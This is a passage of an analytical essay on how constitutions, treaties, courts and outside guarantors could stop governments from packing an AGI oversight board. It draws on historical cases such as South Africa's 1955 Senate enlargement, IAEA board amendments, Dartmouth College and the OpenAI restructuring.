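Even if the government had filled all 41 extra seats and left the other senators in place, it would have had 165 of 248 votes, one short of the two thirds it needed. It reached two thirds because the new voting method also took seats from the opposition. A rule that fixed only the Senate's size, leaving its election method to ordinary law, would have made the plan harder but might not have stopped it.

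*Senate Bill Passed* (1955) in The Press reported that South Africa's old Senate voted 24 to 15 for the enlargement that would swamp it with new members, because the government already had a simple majority there. The interior minister defended the plan by citing Britain, where governments had created or threatened to create new members of the House of Lords in 1713, 1831 and 1911. The Spectator's *Strydom's 'Precedents'* (1955) relayed the opposition leader's reply that Britain's two houses had been in conflict on each occasion, while South Africa's were not.

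The new joint sitting met in February 1956 and defeated an opposition amendment by 170 votes to 65, according to The Press's *Mixed-Blood Voters* (1956). It then revalidated the 1951 act and removed the special protection for the voting right. Two Coloured voters challenged both the enlargement and the new law, but the Appellate Division ruled against them ten to one in November 1956, in *Collins v Minister of the Interior* (reported in 1957).

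Horrell summarises the reasoning in *A Survey of Race Relations in South Africa*. The Chief Justice accepted that the Senate Act had supplied the two-thirds majority, but he considered each step separately. He reasoned that enlarging the Senate needed no special majority because it took away nobody's vote, and that removing the voting right did need one, which the government now had. Justice Oliver Schreiner, the lone dissenter, considered the plan as a whole and held that a Senate created only to supply the missing votes was not a house of Parliament as the constitution meant the term.

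The government had also packed the court, but that doesn't fully explain the ruling, because Albert Centlivres, the Chief Justice who upheld the plan, had written the 1952 judgment against the government. A judge who enforces a procedure strictly may still accept a manoeuvre that follows every written step. Drafters could write Schreiner's view into the constitution by telling courts to strike down any change made to reach a threshold. But judges would then have to decide what legislators intended, and careful legislators would give an innocent reason for adding seats.

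### Locking the composition of the bodies that consent

If changing an AGI board requires a legislature's consent, the legislature's size, quorum, vote-counting rules and method of choosing members need the same protection as the board's composition. The same applies to any court that enforces the procedure. A single clause can protect the board, the bodies that must consent to a change, and the clause itself, which avoids an endless series of protections.

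Two Australian states had a similar weakness. Their upper houses, called Legislative Councils, had appointed members and no fixed size. In 1920 Queensland's Labor government appointed 14 new members to its Council, which voted in 1921 to abolish itself. The New South Wales premier Jack Lang tried the same with 25 appointees in 1925, but failed because some Labor members of the Council voted against abolition or stayed away.

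Germany's new protection for its constitutional court has a milder version of this gap, because ordinary law sets the number of Bundestag seats and most of the voting system. In 2023 the governing parties changed both with their own votes. In 2024 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the changes but objected to how the law applied the 5 per cent threshold for winning seats. Judges can therefore stop a grossly unfair election law, but a party just short of the two thirds of Bundestag seats needed to amend the Basic Law might need only a modest change to reach it. The party would still need a separate two-thirds vote in the Bundesrat.

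In the United States, Congress can admit new states by ordinary law, and each new state brings two senators and a vote on constitutional amendments. The Constitution guarantees each state equal representation in the Senate but does not fix the number of states. Packing the Senate this way would be slow and conspicuous, but it is hard to rule out because people have good reasons to want statehood that are unrelated to an AI board.

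The South African Senate also shows that a government that packs a chamber may need the extra votes only briefly. In 1960, four years after the joint sitting, another act shrank the Senate and restored proportional election. If any change to a body whose consent is required took effect only after the next election, the legislators who made the change could not use it immediately.

### When courts enforce a special procedure

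Courts are most willing to hold a legislature to a special procedure when a higher law makes that procedure binding. The leading example is from New South Wales, where Parliament added section 7A to the state constitution in 1929. The section required a majority of voters to approve, in a referendum, any bill to abolish the Legislative Council or alter its powers. Repealing section 7A also required a referendum, although Parliament had passed it by an ordinary vote without holding one.

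A new government pushed two bills through both houses in 1930, one repealing section 7A and the other abolishing the Council. Members of the Council sued, and the state Supreme Court barred the government from presenting the bills for royal assent, the last step in making them law, until voters approved them. The High Court of Australia (1931) upheld that order by three votes to two. The Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for much of the British Empire, agreed in *Attorney-General for New South Wales v. Trethowan* (1932).

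The government argued that one legislature cannot bind the next. The Privy Council relied on the Colonial Laws Validity Act 1865, a British statute that let colonial legislatures change their own constitution, powers and procedure, provided they did so in whatever "manner and form" the existing law required. Section 7A was part of that law. George Rich, one of the Australian judges, had given the further reason that section 7A made the voters part of the legislature for this purpose.

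The order stopped the bills before they became law, so nobody had to reverse anything. For an AGI board, this timing would remove the risk, raised by Canada's Nadon case, of invalid members voting while a lawsuit runs. But the 1865 act covered only laws about the legislature itself, which would not include an entrenched clause about an AGI board, so *Trethowan* gives such a clause little direct support. The legal scholar Ian Loveland also finds the London judgment superficial, with only three pages of reasoning.

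Australian courts have not always enforced such procedures strictly. In 2003 the High Court of Australia held that Western Australia could not change its system of electoral districts without an absolute majority of members in each house. Johnston, in *Attorney General (WA) v Marquet*, writes that the ruling reversed a 25-year trend in which these procedures had not significantly limited the state's Parliament. The rule protected how voters choose the legislature, a kind of protection the South African Senate lacked.

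A case from Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, is closer to board packing because it concerned who appoints the members of a tribunal. The constitution gave an independent Judicial Service Commission the sole power to appoint judicial officers, but a 1958 act set up tribunals to try bribery cases and let the government choose their members. Changing the constitution required the votes of two thirds of the members of the House of Representatives and a certificate from the Speaker confirming them, which the act lacked.

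P. Ranasinghe, whom one of these tribunals had convicted, challenged the appointments. The Supreme Court of Ceylon ruled that royal assent could not make up for the missing certificate (*P. Ranasinghe v. The Bribery Commissioner*, New Law Reports). In *The Bribery Commissioner v. Ranasinghe* (1964, reported 1965), the Privy Council agreed that judges could check how Parliament had passed the act and that the members had not been validly appointed, which made the conviction invalid.

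*Ranasinghe* supports a rule that no one may sit on an AGI board unless the body named in the constitution appointed them. Under the procedure in that case, however, a false certificate from the Speaker might have protected the act from challenge because, as the case summary *The Bribery Commissioner v Ranasinghe* notes, the certificate was conclusive for all purposes. Instead of a conclusive certificate, an AGI board's constitution should require a public roll call that a court can check.

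### Congress and Westminster

A clause in an act of Congress requiring a two-thirds vote to change the board would not bind later Congresses. Each house may adopt a supermajority rule for itself, but it can drop or waive the rule just as easily. The House of Representatives did this with its 1995 rule requiring a three-fifths vote to raise income tax rates.

Courts would be unlikely to enforce such a rule. Since *Marshall Field & Co. v. Clark* (1892), federal judges have generally accepted the signatures of the two houses' presiding officers as proof that Congress passed a bill. A challenger like Ranasinghe would therefore struggle even to prove that the required vote never took place.

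The orthodox view is a little less settled in the United Kingdom, though under it a simple majority could still repeal the two-thirds requirement that protects the royal charter on press regulation. *Trethowan* does not change this, because the UK Parliament is not bound by a higher statute, as New South Wales was by the 1865 act. But in *R (Jackson) v Attorney General* (2005), two senior judges, Lord Steyn and Baroness Hale, suggested that Parliament might be able to redefine itself for a particular purpose, for instance by requiring a two-thirds vote in each house. Their reasoning, which resembles that of the South African judges in 1952, did not decide the case, and no British court has since enforced such a requirement against Parliament.

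The House of Lords could not serve as a dependable second chamber either. Ministers can recommend any number of new members, and the Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949 let the Commons pass most bills without the Lords' consent after a delay of about a year.

Since 2016, the Scottish Parliament has needed the votes of two thirds of its members to change its size, its electoral system or who may vote. This rule directly protects the composition of the legislature, which the South African constitution failed to do. It binds the Scottish Parliament because Westminster imposed it, but Westminster could repeal it by a simple majority.

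## Anchoring the board in a treaty

If a treaty sets an AGI board's composition rules, changing them requires the consent of foreign governments, which answer to different voters. Even a party that wins every chamber at home and enough votes to amend the constitution can't amend the treaty alone, so one landslide election is much less likely to be enough to change the rules.

Treaties differ in how many governments must agree to an amendment. An amendment to the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, needs two thirds of the votes at a conference of all members and then formal acceptance by two thirds of all members. It then takes effect for every member, including any that opposed it, under the clause reproduced in the notes to *22 U.S.C. § 2026*. Other treaties require every party to accept an amendment, which gives each state a veto. Under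 a two-thirds rule, a large bloc can impose a new board composition on the rest.

A treaty might create an international board on which governments hold seats, or it might oblige one country to keep its national board in a stated form. Someone trying to pack an international board has to win over other governments or bring in friendly ones. With a national board, the likely packer is the government that signed the treaty, so the protection depends on how easily that government can escape the treaty.

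### Ways out of a treaty

Most treaties let a party leave after giving notice. The US Constitution requires two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty but does not specify who may end one, and Presidents have done so alone. When Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) without deciding who had the power. In 2020 the Trump administration left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over military sites, without giving Congress the 120 days' warning that a recent statute required. Congress has since barred the President from leaving NATO without an act of Congress or the consent of two thirds of the Senate, but lawyers dispute whether such a law binds a President.

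A treaty may protect a board from a President acting alone less well than an ordinary statute would, because the President might be able to leave the treaty but cannot repeal a statute. Sponsors of a US board would need to put the composition rules in both, so that the statute would still apply if the President left the treaty.

A longer notice period helps a little. The Philippines gave notice in 2018 that it was leaving the International Criminal Court, and its withdrawal took effect a year later. The court kept jurisdiction over earlier crimes, and in 2025 the Philippine authorities arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte on its warrant. An AGI treaty could likewise keep the board in charge of models the project trained before the withdrawal. But the board may need to act faster than a court, which can try crimes years later, because regaining control of a dangerous model after a year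 may be too late.

A government can also stay in a treaty and break it. In June 2025, the IAEA Board of Governors found that Iran had failed to meet its inspection obligations (IAEA, 2026). A year later, Iran had still not let inspectors return to the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States had bombed (Dawn, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks*, 2026). North Korea left the agency in 1994 after a similar finding (Wikipedia, *Member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency*). Extra members on a national AI board would be much easier to detect than hidden uranium, but the other parties would still have to choose between protesting and retaliating.

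In the United States, Congress can override a treaty at home by passing a statute. The Supreme Court held in *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888) that treaties and statutes have equal rank, so the later one prevails in US courts, though the country remains bound internationally. Congress does have to make clear that it intends to override the treaty. In 1987 it passed an act against the Palestine Liberation Organization, which the Justice Department used to try to close the organisation's mission to the UN in New York. A federal judge refused in 1988 because Congress had not plainly stated that it meant to override the agreement under which the US hosts the UN. A bill that added four named seats to an AGI board would leave no doubt that Congress meant to override a treaty fixing the board's size.

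Some treaties don't become enforceable US law until Congress passes a statute to carry them out. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the US had to review the convictions of a group of Mexican prisoners. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that this ruling did not bind American courts, and Texas executed one of the prisoners that August.

A treaty also cannot override the US Constitution, as *Reid v. Covert* (1957) established in a case about military trials of American civilians abroad. The Constitution reserves the appointment of federal officers to the President, courts and heads of departments, so a challenger could argue that board members chosen by other governments cannot lawfully give binding orders to a federal AGI project. Some countries have accepted foreign-appointed judges, but their constitutions allow it.

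The force of a treaty in domestic law varies by country. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2015 that the Bundestag may override a tax treaty with a later statute. Dutch courts must set aside any statute that conflicts with a directly binding treaty provision, and the Dutch parliament can approve a treaty that departs from the constitution by a two-thirds majority in each chamber. A treaty would therefore strongly protect the size and selection rules of a board in The Hague against later Dutch legislation. If one US political party held both Congress and the White House and wanted to change those rules, the main protection would be how the other countries in the treaty were willing to respond.

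### Boards whose seats a treaty already fixes

The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors resembles an international AGI board more than most treaty bodies do, because it oversees a dangerous technology and judges whether states have kept their commitments. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces seven decades of attempts to change who sits on the board. The UN Security Council has a similar history, having been enlarged only once since its creation.

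| Body | Change in seats | Approved | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board | 23 to 25 | 1961 | 1963 |
| UN Security Council | 11 to 15 | 1963 | 1965 |
| IAEA Board | 25 to 34 | 1970 | 1973 |
| IAEA Board | 35 to 43 | 1999 | Not by late 2026 |

A separate amendment gave China the 35th seat on the IAEA's Board. The amendment of 1 October 1999 would raise the number of seats that the outgoing Board fills from 13 to 18, and the number that the General Conference elects from 22 to 25. By June 2025, only 68 of the 120 states needed had accepted it, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025). Niger and Senegal have since brought the total to 70, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute*. The United States, Russia, China and India are not on the list of states that have accepted it.

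The number of acceptances the amendment needs has grown faster than the number it has received. By August 2007, 47 states had accepted it and it needed 96, a gap of 49. Another 21 states accepted it over the next 18 years, but so many countries joined the agency that the gap grew to 52.

Even with 120 acceptances, the amendment would not take effect until 90 per cent of those voting approved a list assigning every member state to one of eight geographical areas. Mayhew attributes this condition to Arab governments that would not accept Israel in their area before there was peace in the Middle East. No list has passed, and some governments told Mayhew that even the existence of a draft was too sensitive to discuss.

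This history is better evidence that a treaty can keep a board from changing than that it can stop a deliberate attempt to pack it. Most proposals to enlarge the IAEA Board came from developing countries that wanted fairer representation. The closest to packing was a Soviet call in 1961 to divide the seats equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral states, which would have ended what Moscow called an automatic Western majority. The Soviet Union never formally proposed this, so it did not test whether the treaty could prevent packing.

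The statute has protected seats much better than informal promises have. Its negotiators had an unwritten understanding that Africa and the Middle East would get one of the three elected seats that the text left open to any area. Morocco stood for that seat at the first election, in 1957, and lost. Informal groups of states also control who can stand for election, because a country that belongs to no area group is ineligible. Kazakhstan tried for three decades to join one before the Far East group admitted it after the 2025 conference. If an AGI treaty also let informal groups decide who can stand, existing members could keep a qualified country off the board without amending the treaty.

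The UN Charter sets the size of the Security Council, and amending it requires ratification by two thirds of all members, including all five permanent members. In December 1963 the General Assembly voted 97 to 11 to add four elected seats, which would take the Council from 11 to 15. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained, yet all five permanent members had ratified the change by the end of August 1965. The amendment also raised the number of votes needed for a decision from seven to nine, because seven would no longer be a majority. UN membership has grown from 113 to 193 since the 1963 vote, but the Council still has 15 seats.

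Two permanent seats on the UN Security Council have changed hands without an amendment to the UN Charter. In 1971 the General Assembly recognised the government in Beijing as China's representative, in place of the one in Taiwan, and in 1991 Russia took over the Soviet seat after a letter from Boris Yeltsin. A treaty that gives a seat to a country lets whoever governs that country choose its representative. A US President could therefore replace the American member of an international AGI board whenever that member objected to a model, unless the treaty also protected individual members' terms.

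The EU treaties protect individual members of the European Central Bank's Executive Board by giving them eight-year terms that governments can't renew. The treaties also fix the board at six members, and changing either rule requires ratification by every EU country. But governments still control appointments, and the treaties set no deadline for filling a seat. In 2012, governments left one of the six seats empty for about six months during a dispute with the European Parliament over the lack of women on the board.

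The bank's larger Governing Council consists of those six people and the head of each euro-area national central bank. It has grown from 17 members in 1999 to 27 in 2026 without an amendment to add seats, because each country that adopts the euro brings one. The Executive Board's share of the votes would have fallen from 35 to 22 per cent, but since 2015 the national governors have shared 15 votes in rotation, which keeps the board's share at 29 per cent. Drafters of an AGI treaty would need a similar cap on votes if each new member country also brought one.

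The ECB's lock is stronger than the IAEA's mainly because EU law overrides national statutes and the EU's Court of Justice can enforce it. In 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption authority barred the country's central bank governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, from his duties during a bribery investigation. The court annulled the ban in February 2019 because Latvia had not produced enough evidence of misconduct. A government could escape these rules altogether only by leaving the EU, which would mean up to two years of negotiation and the loss of every other benefit of membership. An AGI treaty on its own would be much easier to abandon, which is a reason to tie it to trade or defence commitments that governments want to keep.

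### The existing AI treaty leaves composition open

The first binding international treaty on AI does very little to lock in an oversight board's size or selection rules. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the treaty for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Each party must have at least one mechanism to oversee compliance. These mechanisms must work independently and impartially, with the powers, expertise and resources they need.

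The convention doesn't fix how many people sit on an oversight body, who appoints them or how long they serve. A government could double the size of its board, fill the new seats with allies and still claim the board was independent. Other parties could dispute this, but the convention requires only that they negotiate or use another peaceful method of their choice. The convention's rules are hard to change because all parties must accept any amendment, but those rules barely cover composition. A party can also leave three to four months after giving notice.

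A state-run AGI project might not fall under the convention. The convention excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to work that protects their national security interests. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. These exceptions would often cover votes on whether to train a model or use it inside the project.

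The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign the convention (Eunews, 2024), which had 21 signatories in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Ratification has been slower. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 and Bosnia and Herzegovina on 28 October (Council of Europe, *Recent Changes for Treaties*, May and October 2026). They appear to be the only parties to have done so by early November. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including three by Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. If three more member states ratified in December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

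### Intelsat for AGI: who could change the rules

The fullest treaty design for an AGI project is "Intelsat for AGI", which the philosopher William MacAskill proposes in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It is based on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications system. The nine founding members would be the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. A board of governors would run the project, and the members would ban frontier training outside it.

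Countries would vote in proportion to their equity. Companies could buy equity but couldn't vote. The US would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. The plan reserves 10 per cent for countries in good standing, which mainly means those that don't train frontier models without permission. Later buyers could take the remaining 23 per cent in stages.

Only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment would sit on the board. If the eight smaller founders split their 15 per cent by the size of their economies, New Zealand would hold about 0.2 per cent and have no seat. The board would grow as other countries bought stakes above the threshold. But because votes depend on equity, anyone trying to pack the board would care more about who holds the shares than about the number of governors.

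The US could take most decisions alone, since these need only a simple majority. Major decisions include deploying a model and releasing its weights (the learned numbers that make it work). In the main text, these need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The draft treaty in the appendix expressly counts amendments as major decisions but requires only two thirds of the votes, which could let the US rewrite the treaty by itself.

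Suppose first that all 100 points of equity vote, so an amendment needs 66.7. Everyone except the US together holds 48 points, so no amendment can pass without US consent. The US needs 14.7 points from others. The eight other founders have 15, so the nine together could just pass an amendment, but any founder with more than a third of a point could block it by refusing, unless another country made up the difference. The US and the countries in good standing would have only 62 points, too few to pass an amendment.

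The result changes once companies buy in. If companies hold c points and only voting equity counts, the US share of the vote is

52/(100 − c),

which reaches two thirds when c is 22. If companies bought all 23 points, the US would hold 52/77, or 67.5 per cent, and could amend the treaty alone under the draft. It might have the same share on the first day, before anyone had bought the 23 points, if unsold equity didn't count either.

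| Equity that counts in the vote | US share | US can amend alone under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 points | 52.0% | No |
| All except the 23 points for later buyers | 67.5% | Yes |
| Only the founders' 67 points | 77.6% | Yes |

Counting non-voting equity in the total would have the opposite effect. If neither the 23 points nor the 10 reserved points carried votes but the threshold stayed at 66.7, an amendment would need almost every founder's vote. The draft doesn't specify which total to use, so it could be read as giving the US full control of the treaty or as making the treaty nearly impossible to amend.

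A US government could also create the favourable case deliberately. The draft treats excluding a willing country from membership as a major decision, but not the timing or allocation of equity sales. With 52 per cent of the votes, the US could direct those sales towards companies, pass the two-thirds mark and then amend the composition rules. South Africa's government did something similar in 1955, when it used a simple majority to remake the Senate, which later gave it a two-thirds vote.

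Requiring the founders' agreement, as in the main text, would block this, because the US would need five other founders to agree whatever its share of the votes. Capping any one country's voting share would also work if changing the cap required the founders' agreement too.

Forethought gives the US a majority to make the plan acceptable in Washington. A footnote in the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, states the assumption that the US would not accept less influence, and another reports growing doubt about whether an international project is desirable at all. The other founders would have some leverage if the US broke the treaty, because they could withhold chips or the machines that make them, though this leverage would weaken if AGI helped the US build its own supply chain. Under the plan, they would also hold parts of the encrypted model weights.

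### An agreement with an end date

The draft treaty is interim. Members would have to make a definitive one within five years of developing AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. If AGI arrived in 2030, the founding votes could last until 2035, and the board might make its most important decisions in that time. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when the project had reached AGI, which would start the five-year period. The draft doesn't specify who appoints that committee, so someone trying to pack the board could try to capture the committee as well.

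Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the original Intelsat also began this way. Under the interim agreements of 1964, the US started with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and a limit on new members' votes kept its share from falling below 50.5 per cent. Important decisions needed the US's votes plus another 12.5 per cent, so at least some European members had to agree. The extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement on budgets, contracts, launches or satellites. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them.

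Negotiations on permanent terms opened in February 1969, and the new agreements took effect four years later. They capped the US vote at 40 per cent, however much the US used the system, and moved management from an American company to Intelsat itself. To get a quick deal in 1964, the US had accepted that the permanent terms would probably be less favourable to it.

That precedent is encouraging for the smaller founders, but the US still needed other countries in 1969. A satellite network is of little use without ground stations abroad, and Washington wanted the prestige of a shared system. A country that controlled AGI might need its partners much less when the terms were renegotiated. It could also gain by delaying, because the draft has no rule for what happens if the members miss the deadline. If the interim terms continued, the US would keep its 52 per cent, and if they lapsed, the project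 would have no agreed board. The treaty could instead set a fallback in advance, such as a 40 per cent cap on any country's vote that takes effect on the deadline unless the founders agree otherwise.

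## Giving an outside body the power to enforce the rules

If a government adds four seats to an AGI board in breach of a constitution or treaty, the new members will vote until someone with authority stops them. The sitting members can object, but the government's appointees can now outvote them. An external guarantor can act because it is independent of both the board and the government. It can strike down an unlawful change, fill some seats itself, or veto amendments to the composition rules.

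| Job | Who starts the process | How fast relief comes | What makes it effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike down a change | Someone with a right to sue | Days for an emergency order, months or years for a judgment | Project staff treat the packed board's votes as void |
| Fill seats | The guarantor, when a seat opens | When the appointee takes office | The other members and the project accept the appointee |
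| Veto amendments | The government, by asking for consent | At once, since the rule stays as it is | Courts and officials ignore an amendment made without consent |

Establishing the right to sue is a serious obstacle in the United States, because federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have suffered a concrete injury themselves. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court held that members of Congress who had lost a vote could not sue to challenge the resulting law. The same requirement makes party-balance rules on federal commissions hard to enforce. A board member whose vote has lost weight would have a better claim to that right, so the founding statute should expressly let any sitting member sue.

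A guarantor that fills board seats can enforce the rules without suing, but only if it fills enough seats to block approvals. If approvals take two thirds of a nine-member board, it needs four seats, because with three the other six members could still approve a decision on their own. The government could overcome that block by adding seats, so this works only if the board's size is also fixed.

In Britain, universities founded by royal charter have long needed the Privy Council's approval to amend their charters. Ministers decide what the Privy Council approves, so this veto protects a university from its own governors but not from the government.

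### Dartmouth College and its nine extra trustees

One of the earliest clear cases of board packing to reach a court involved Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. The college's royal charter of 1769 provided for 12 trustees, who chose their own successors. In 1815 the trustees dismissed the college's president, John Wheelock, and the quarrel became a party issue. The Republicans won the next state elections and in June 1816 passed an act that raised the number of trustees to 21, with the governor and his council appointing the nine new ones. If all nine sided with the state, it would need only two of the original trustees for a majority.

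The original trustees stayed away, leaving the enlarged board without a quorum, so in December the legislature lowered the quorum to nine. The state's new Dartmouth University took over the buildings, and the old college taught in rented rooms.

The old trustees sued William Woodward, the treasurer, who had sided with the state and kept the college's seal and account books. They lost in New Hampshire, where the judges considered the college a public institution. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to one in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), 31 months after the act. Chief Justice Marshall held that the charter was a contract and that the state had violated the US Constitution's ban on states impairing contracts by handing control to the governor's appointees.

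Marshall's reasoning would probably not protect a public AGI board, because he accepted that a legislature may freely change a body it creates to help run the government. Sponsors could instead set up a private board that owns the model weights and licenses them to the government on condition that the board approves each major step. But when Congress breaks a federal contract by changing the law, the usual remedy is money, as it was for the savings banks in *United States v. Winstar* (1996). The board would receive damages, and the government could keep using the model.

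States also learned to avoid Marshall's ruling. Justice Joseph Story pointed out in a separate opinion that a legislature could reserve the power to amend a charter when granting it. States then wrote that reservation into their constitutions and general corporation laws. Delaware's statute reserves the power to amend or repeal its terms and makes those terms part of every company's charter.

In *Miller v. State* (1872), the Supreme Court upheld a New York act that let the city of Rochester choose a majority of a railroad's directors. The state had originally let the city choose four of the 13, and the act raised that to seven. The Court allowed the change because New York had reserved the power to change the charter. A state that charters an AGI board as a corporation could remake it in the same way. Congress could also override the charter by federal law, since the Constitution's ban on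 impairing contracts applies only to states.

### Bosnia's foreign-appointed judges

The constitution of Bosnia and Herzegovina, which is Annex 4 of the 1995 peace agreement, lets the president of the European Court of Human Rights choose three of the nine judges on the country's Constitutional Court. These three can't be citizens of Bosnia or its neighbours. The peace agreement divided the country into two self-governing entities, the Federation and Republika Srpska. The Federation's House of Representatives chooses four of the other judges and Republika Srpska's National Assembly chooses two, so neither entity can fill a majority of the seats.

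The drafters made the method of selecting the three judges easy to change on paper. Starting five years after the first appointments, the national parliament could change it by passing a law, as the Sarajevo law professor Lejla Balić explains in Sarajevo Times' *Balic* (2026). Parliament has had this power for more than two decades without using it. A law needs the consent of both chambers, and representatives of each main ethnic group can obstruct one they consider a threat, so Republika Srpska's parties can't change the method alone.

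They have resisted the court in other ways. The assembly let both of its seats on the court fall vacant between 2022 and 2024. In June 2023 the court dropped its own rule that at least one of the assembly's judges had to attend, and the assembly responded by passing a law against applying the court's rulings. The High Representative, an international official who can impose and annul laws in Bosnia, annulled it. Milorad Dodik, then president of Republika Srpska, signed a decree to bring it into force anyway. Enforcement worked but took two years. A Bosnian court convicted Dodik of defying the High Representative, and he lost the presidency when an appeal court upheld the conviction in August 2025.

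On 2 December 2026 Republika Srpska's assembly asked the three foreign judges on Bosnia's Constitutional Court to resign within 30 days. The vote was 64 to 2 according to Oslobođenje's *NSRS usvojila zahtjev za odlazak stranih sudija iz Ustavnog suda BiH* (2026), but 62 to 2 according to DTT-NET's *Bosnia Serbs attack current composition and decision-making of Constitutional Court top court* (2026). The assembly also asked Bosnia's parliament to change the selection method. Until parliament does so, the assembly wants the president of the European Court of Human Rights to heed Republika Srpska's member of the national presidency when choosing judges.

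The sponsors were reacting to a 19 November ruling against a ban on the symbols of the wartime Bosnian army. According to Oslobođenje, they complained that the seven judges who made the ruling included all three foreigners and nobody chosen by the assembly. But the assembly had helped to cause this by leaving two seats empty, which raised the foreigners' share from three of nine judges to three of seven.

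The assembly admits that it can't dismiss the judges. Balić thinks its demand that they leave has no legal effect, and so does the constitutional lawyer Davor Trlin, cited in *NSRS traži odlazak stranih sudija* (Jerković, 2026). If the three judges resigned, the remaining four would fall short of the court's quorum of five. Letting a guarantor also fill any seat left vacant for six months would make this kind of boycott less useful, but would give outsiders an even larger share of the board.

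The assembly also threatened to treat Annex 4 as breached and suspend all or part of it. Experts quoted in Slobodna Bosna's *NSRS PREDLEŽE ODLAZAK STRANIH SUDIJA ILI SUSPENZIJU ANEKSA 4* (2026) replied that Republika Srpska itself arose from Annex 4. This gives the foreign judges some protection, because their opponents depend on the same document. An AGI statute could protect the oversight board in a similar way, at least from an executive acting alone, by withdrawing the project's funding and legal authority if anyone unlawfully changes the board.

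### Two attorneys general and OpenAI

The elected attorneys general of Delaware and California are the nearest thing to an external guarantor for an existing AGI developer. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI's business, which is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California, and each state's attorney general supervises charities. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

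OpenAI originally planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024 and closed it a year later, after she and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, had won major changes. The nonprofit kept the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee kept the power to halt the release of a model. The two officials had this influence because OpenAI wanted their assurance that they would not object to the restructuring before it went ahead.

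Their power over later changes is weaker. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI gives the attorney general advance notice of several governance changes but no veto over any of them.

| Change | What OpenAI owes California's attorney general |
|---|---|
| Ending the nonprofit's sole right to appoint company directors | 21 days' notice |
| A change in who controls the company, or in its mission | 21 days' notice |
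| A material change to the safety committee's authority | Advance notice, with no set period |
| More seats on the safety committee or the nonprofit's own board | No notice specified |

The last row leaves room for packing, because someone could add loyal members to the safety committee without changing its authority. The agreement requires the committee's chair to sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's, but it doesn't fix the committee's size or specify who else may join. Adding members might count as one of the "significant changes in corporate governance" for which Delaware's terms require advance notice, but not consent.

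Twenty-one days would be enough time to ask a judge for an emergency order, but not to finish a case. The 21 days start only when the attorney general has all the material facts, and the nonprofit must pay reasonable costs for outside experts to review the change. Disputes go to a San Francisco court, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

The attorneys general can also enforce general charity law. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the deal, argues in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that they could intervene if the nonprofit's directors appointed company directors who undermined the nonprofit's mission, or failed to remove them. The coalition also notes that shareholders can remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The nonprofit held 26 per cent of the shares after the restructuring. If each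 share carries one vote, removing a director against the nonprofit's wishes would take about 90 per cent of the other shares, and the nonprofit would still choose the replacement.

The nonprofit is meant to act as a guarantor over the company, which needs the nonprofit's written approval to create new shares that vote on directors. But by October 2026 only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors were not also on the company's board, according to the critical *OpenAI Report Card*. The other nine would in effect be reviewing their own decisions.

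### Foreign shareholders as a deterrent

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes relying on investors instead of a public official. One or more companies would develop AGI and offer shares to buyers around the world. Foreign governments could also invest, with each country perhaps limited to 20 per cent. The host government would still regulate the companies and could stop unsafe development, but it would promise not to nationalise them or force foreign shareholders to sell.

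Bostrom argues that property law is older and better established than any board designed for AGI, and that widespread ownership gives powerful people a reason to defend it. If American politicians, pension funds and foreign states all own shares, a government that seizes the company hurts its own supporters and quarrels with other countries. The company could further discourage seizure by keeping data centres and model weights abroad, where other governments could seize them in response. It could also give foreign governments cryptographic keys that would let a large enough group of them shut down its US data centres.

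Foreign owners could also sue. Delaware lets shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation sue over its public mission if together they own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, and almost any government could afford that stake.

Bostrom is mainly concerned with expropriation, and the argument applies less strongly to packing the board. Investors lose money when a government takes their shares, but they might gain if it packs a cautious safety board with people who approve models faster. They would have a strong reason to resist only if they expected the new board to hurt profits or cause a disaster.

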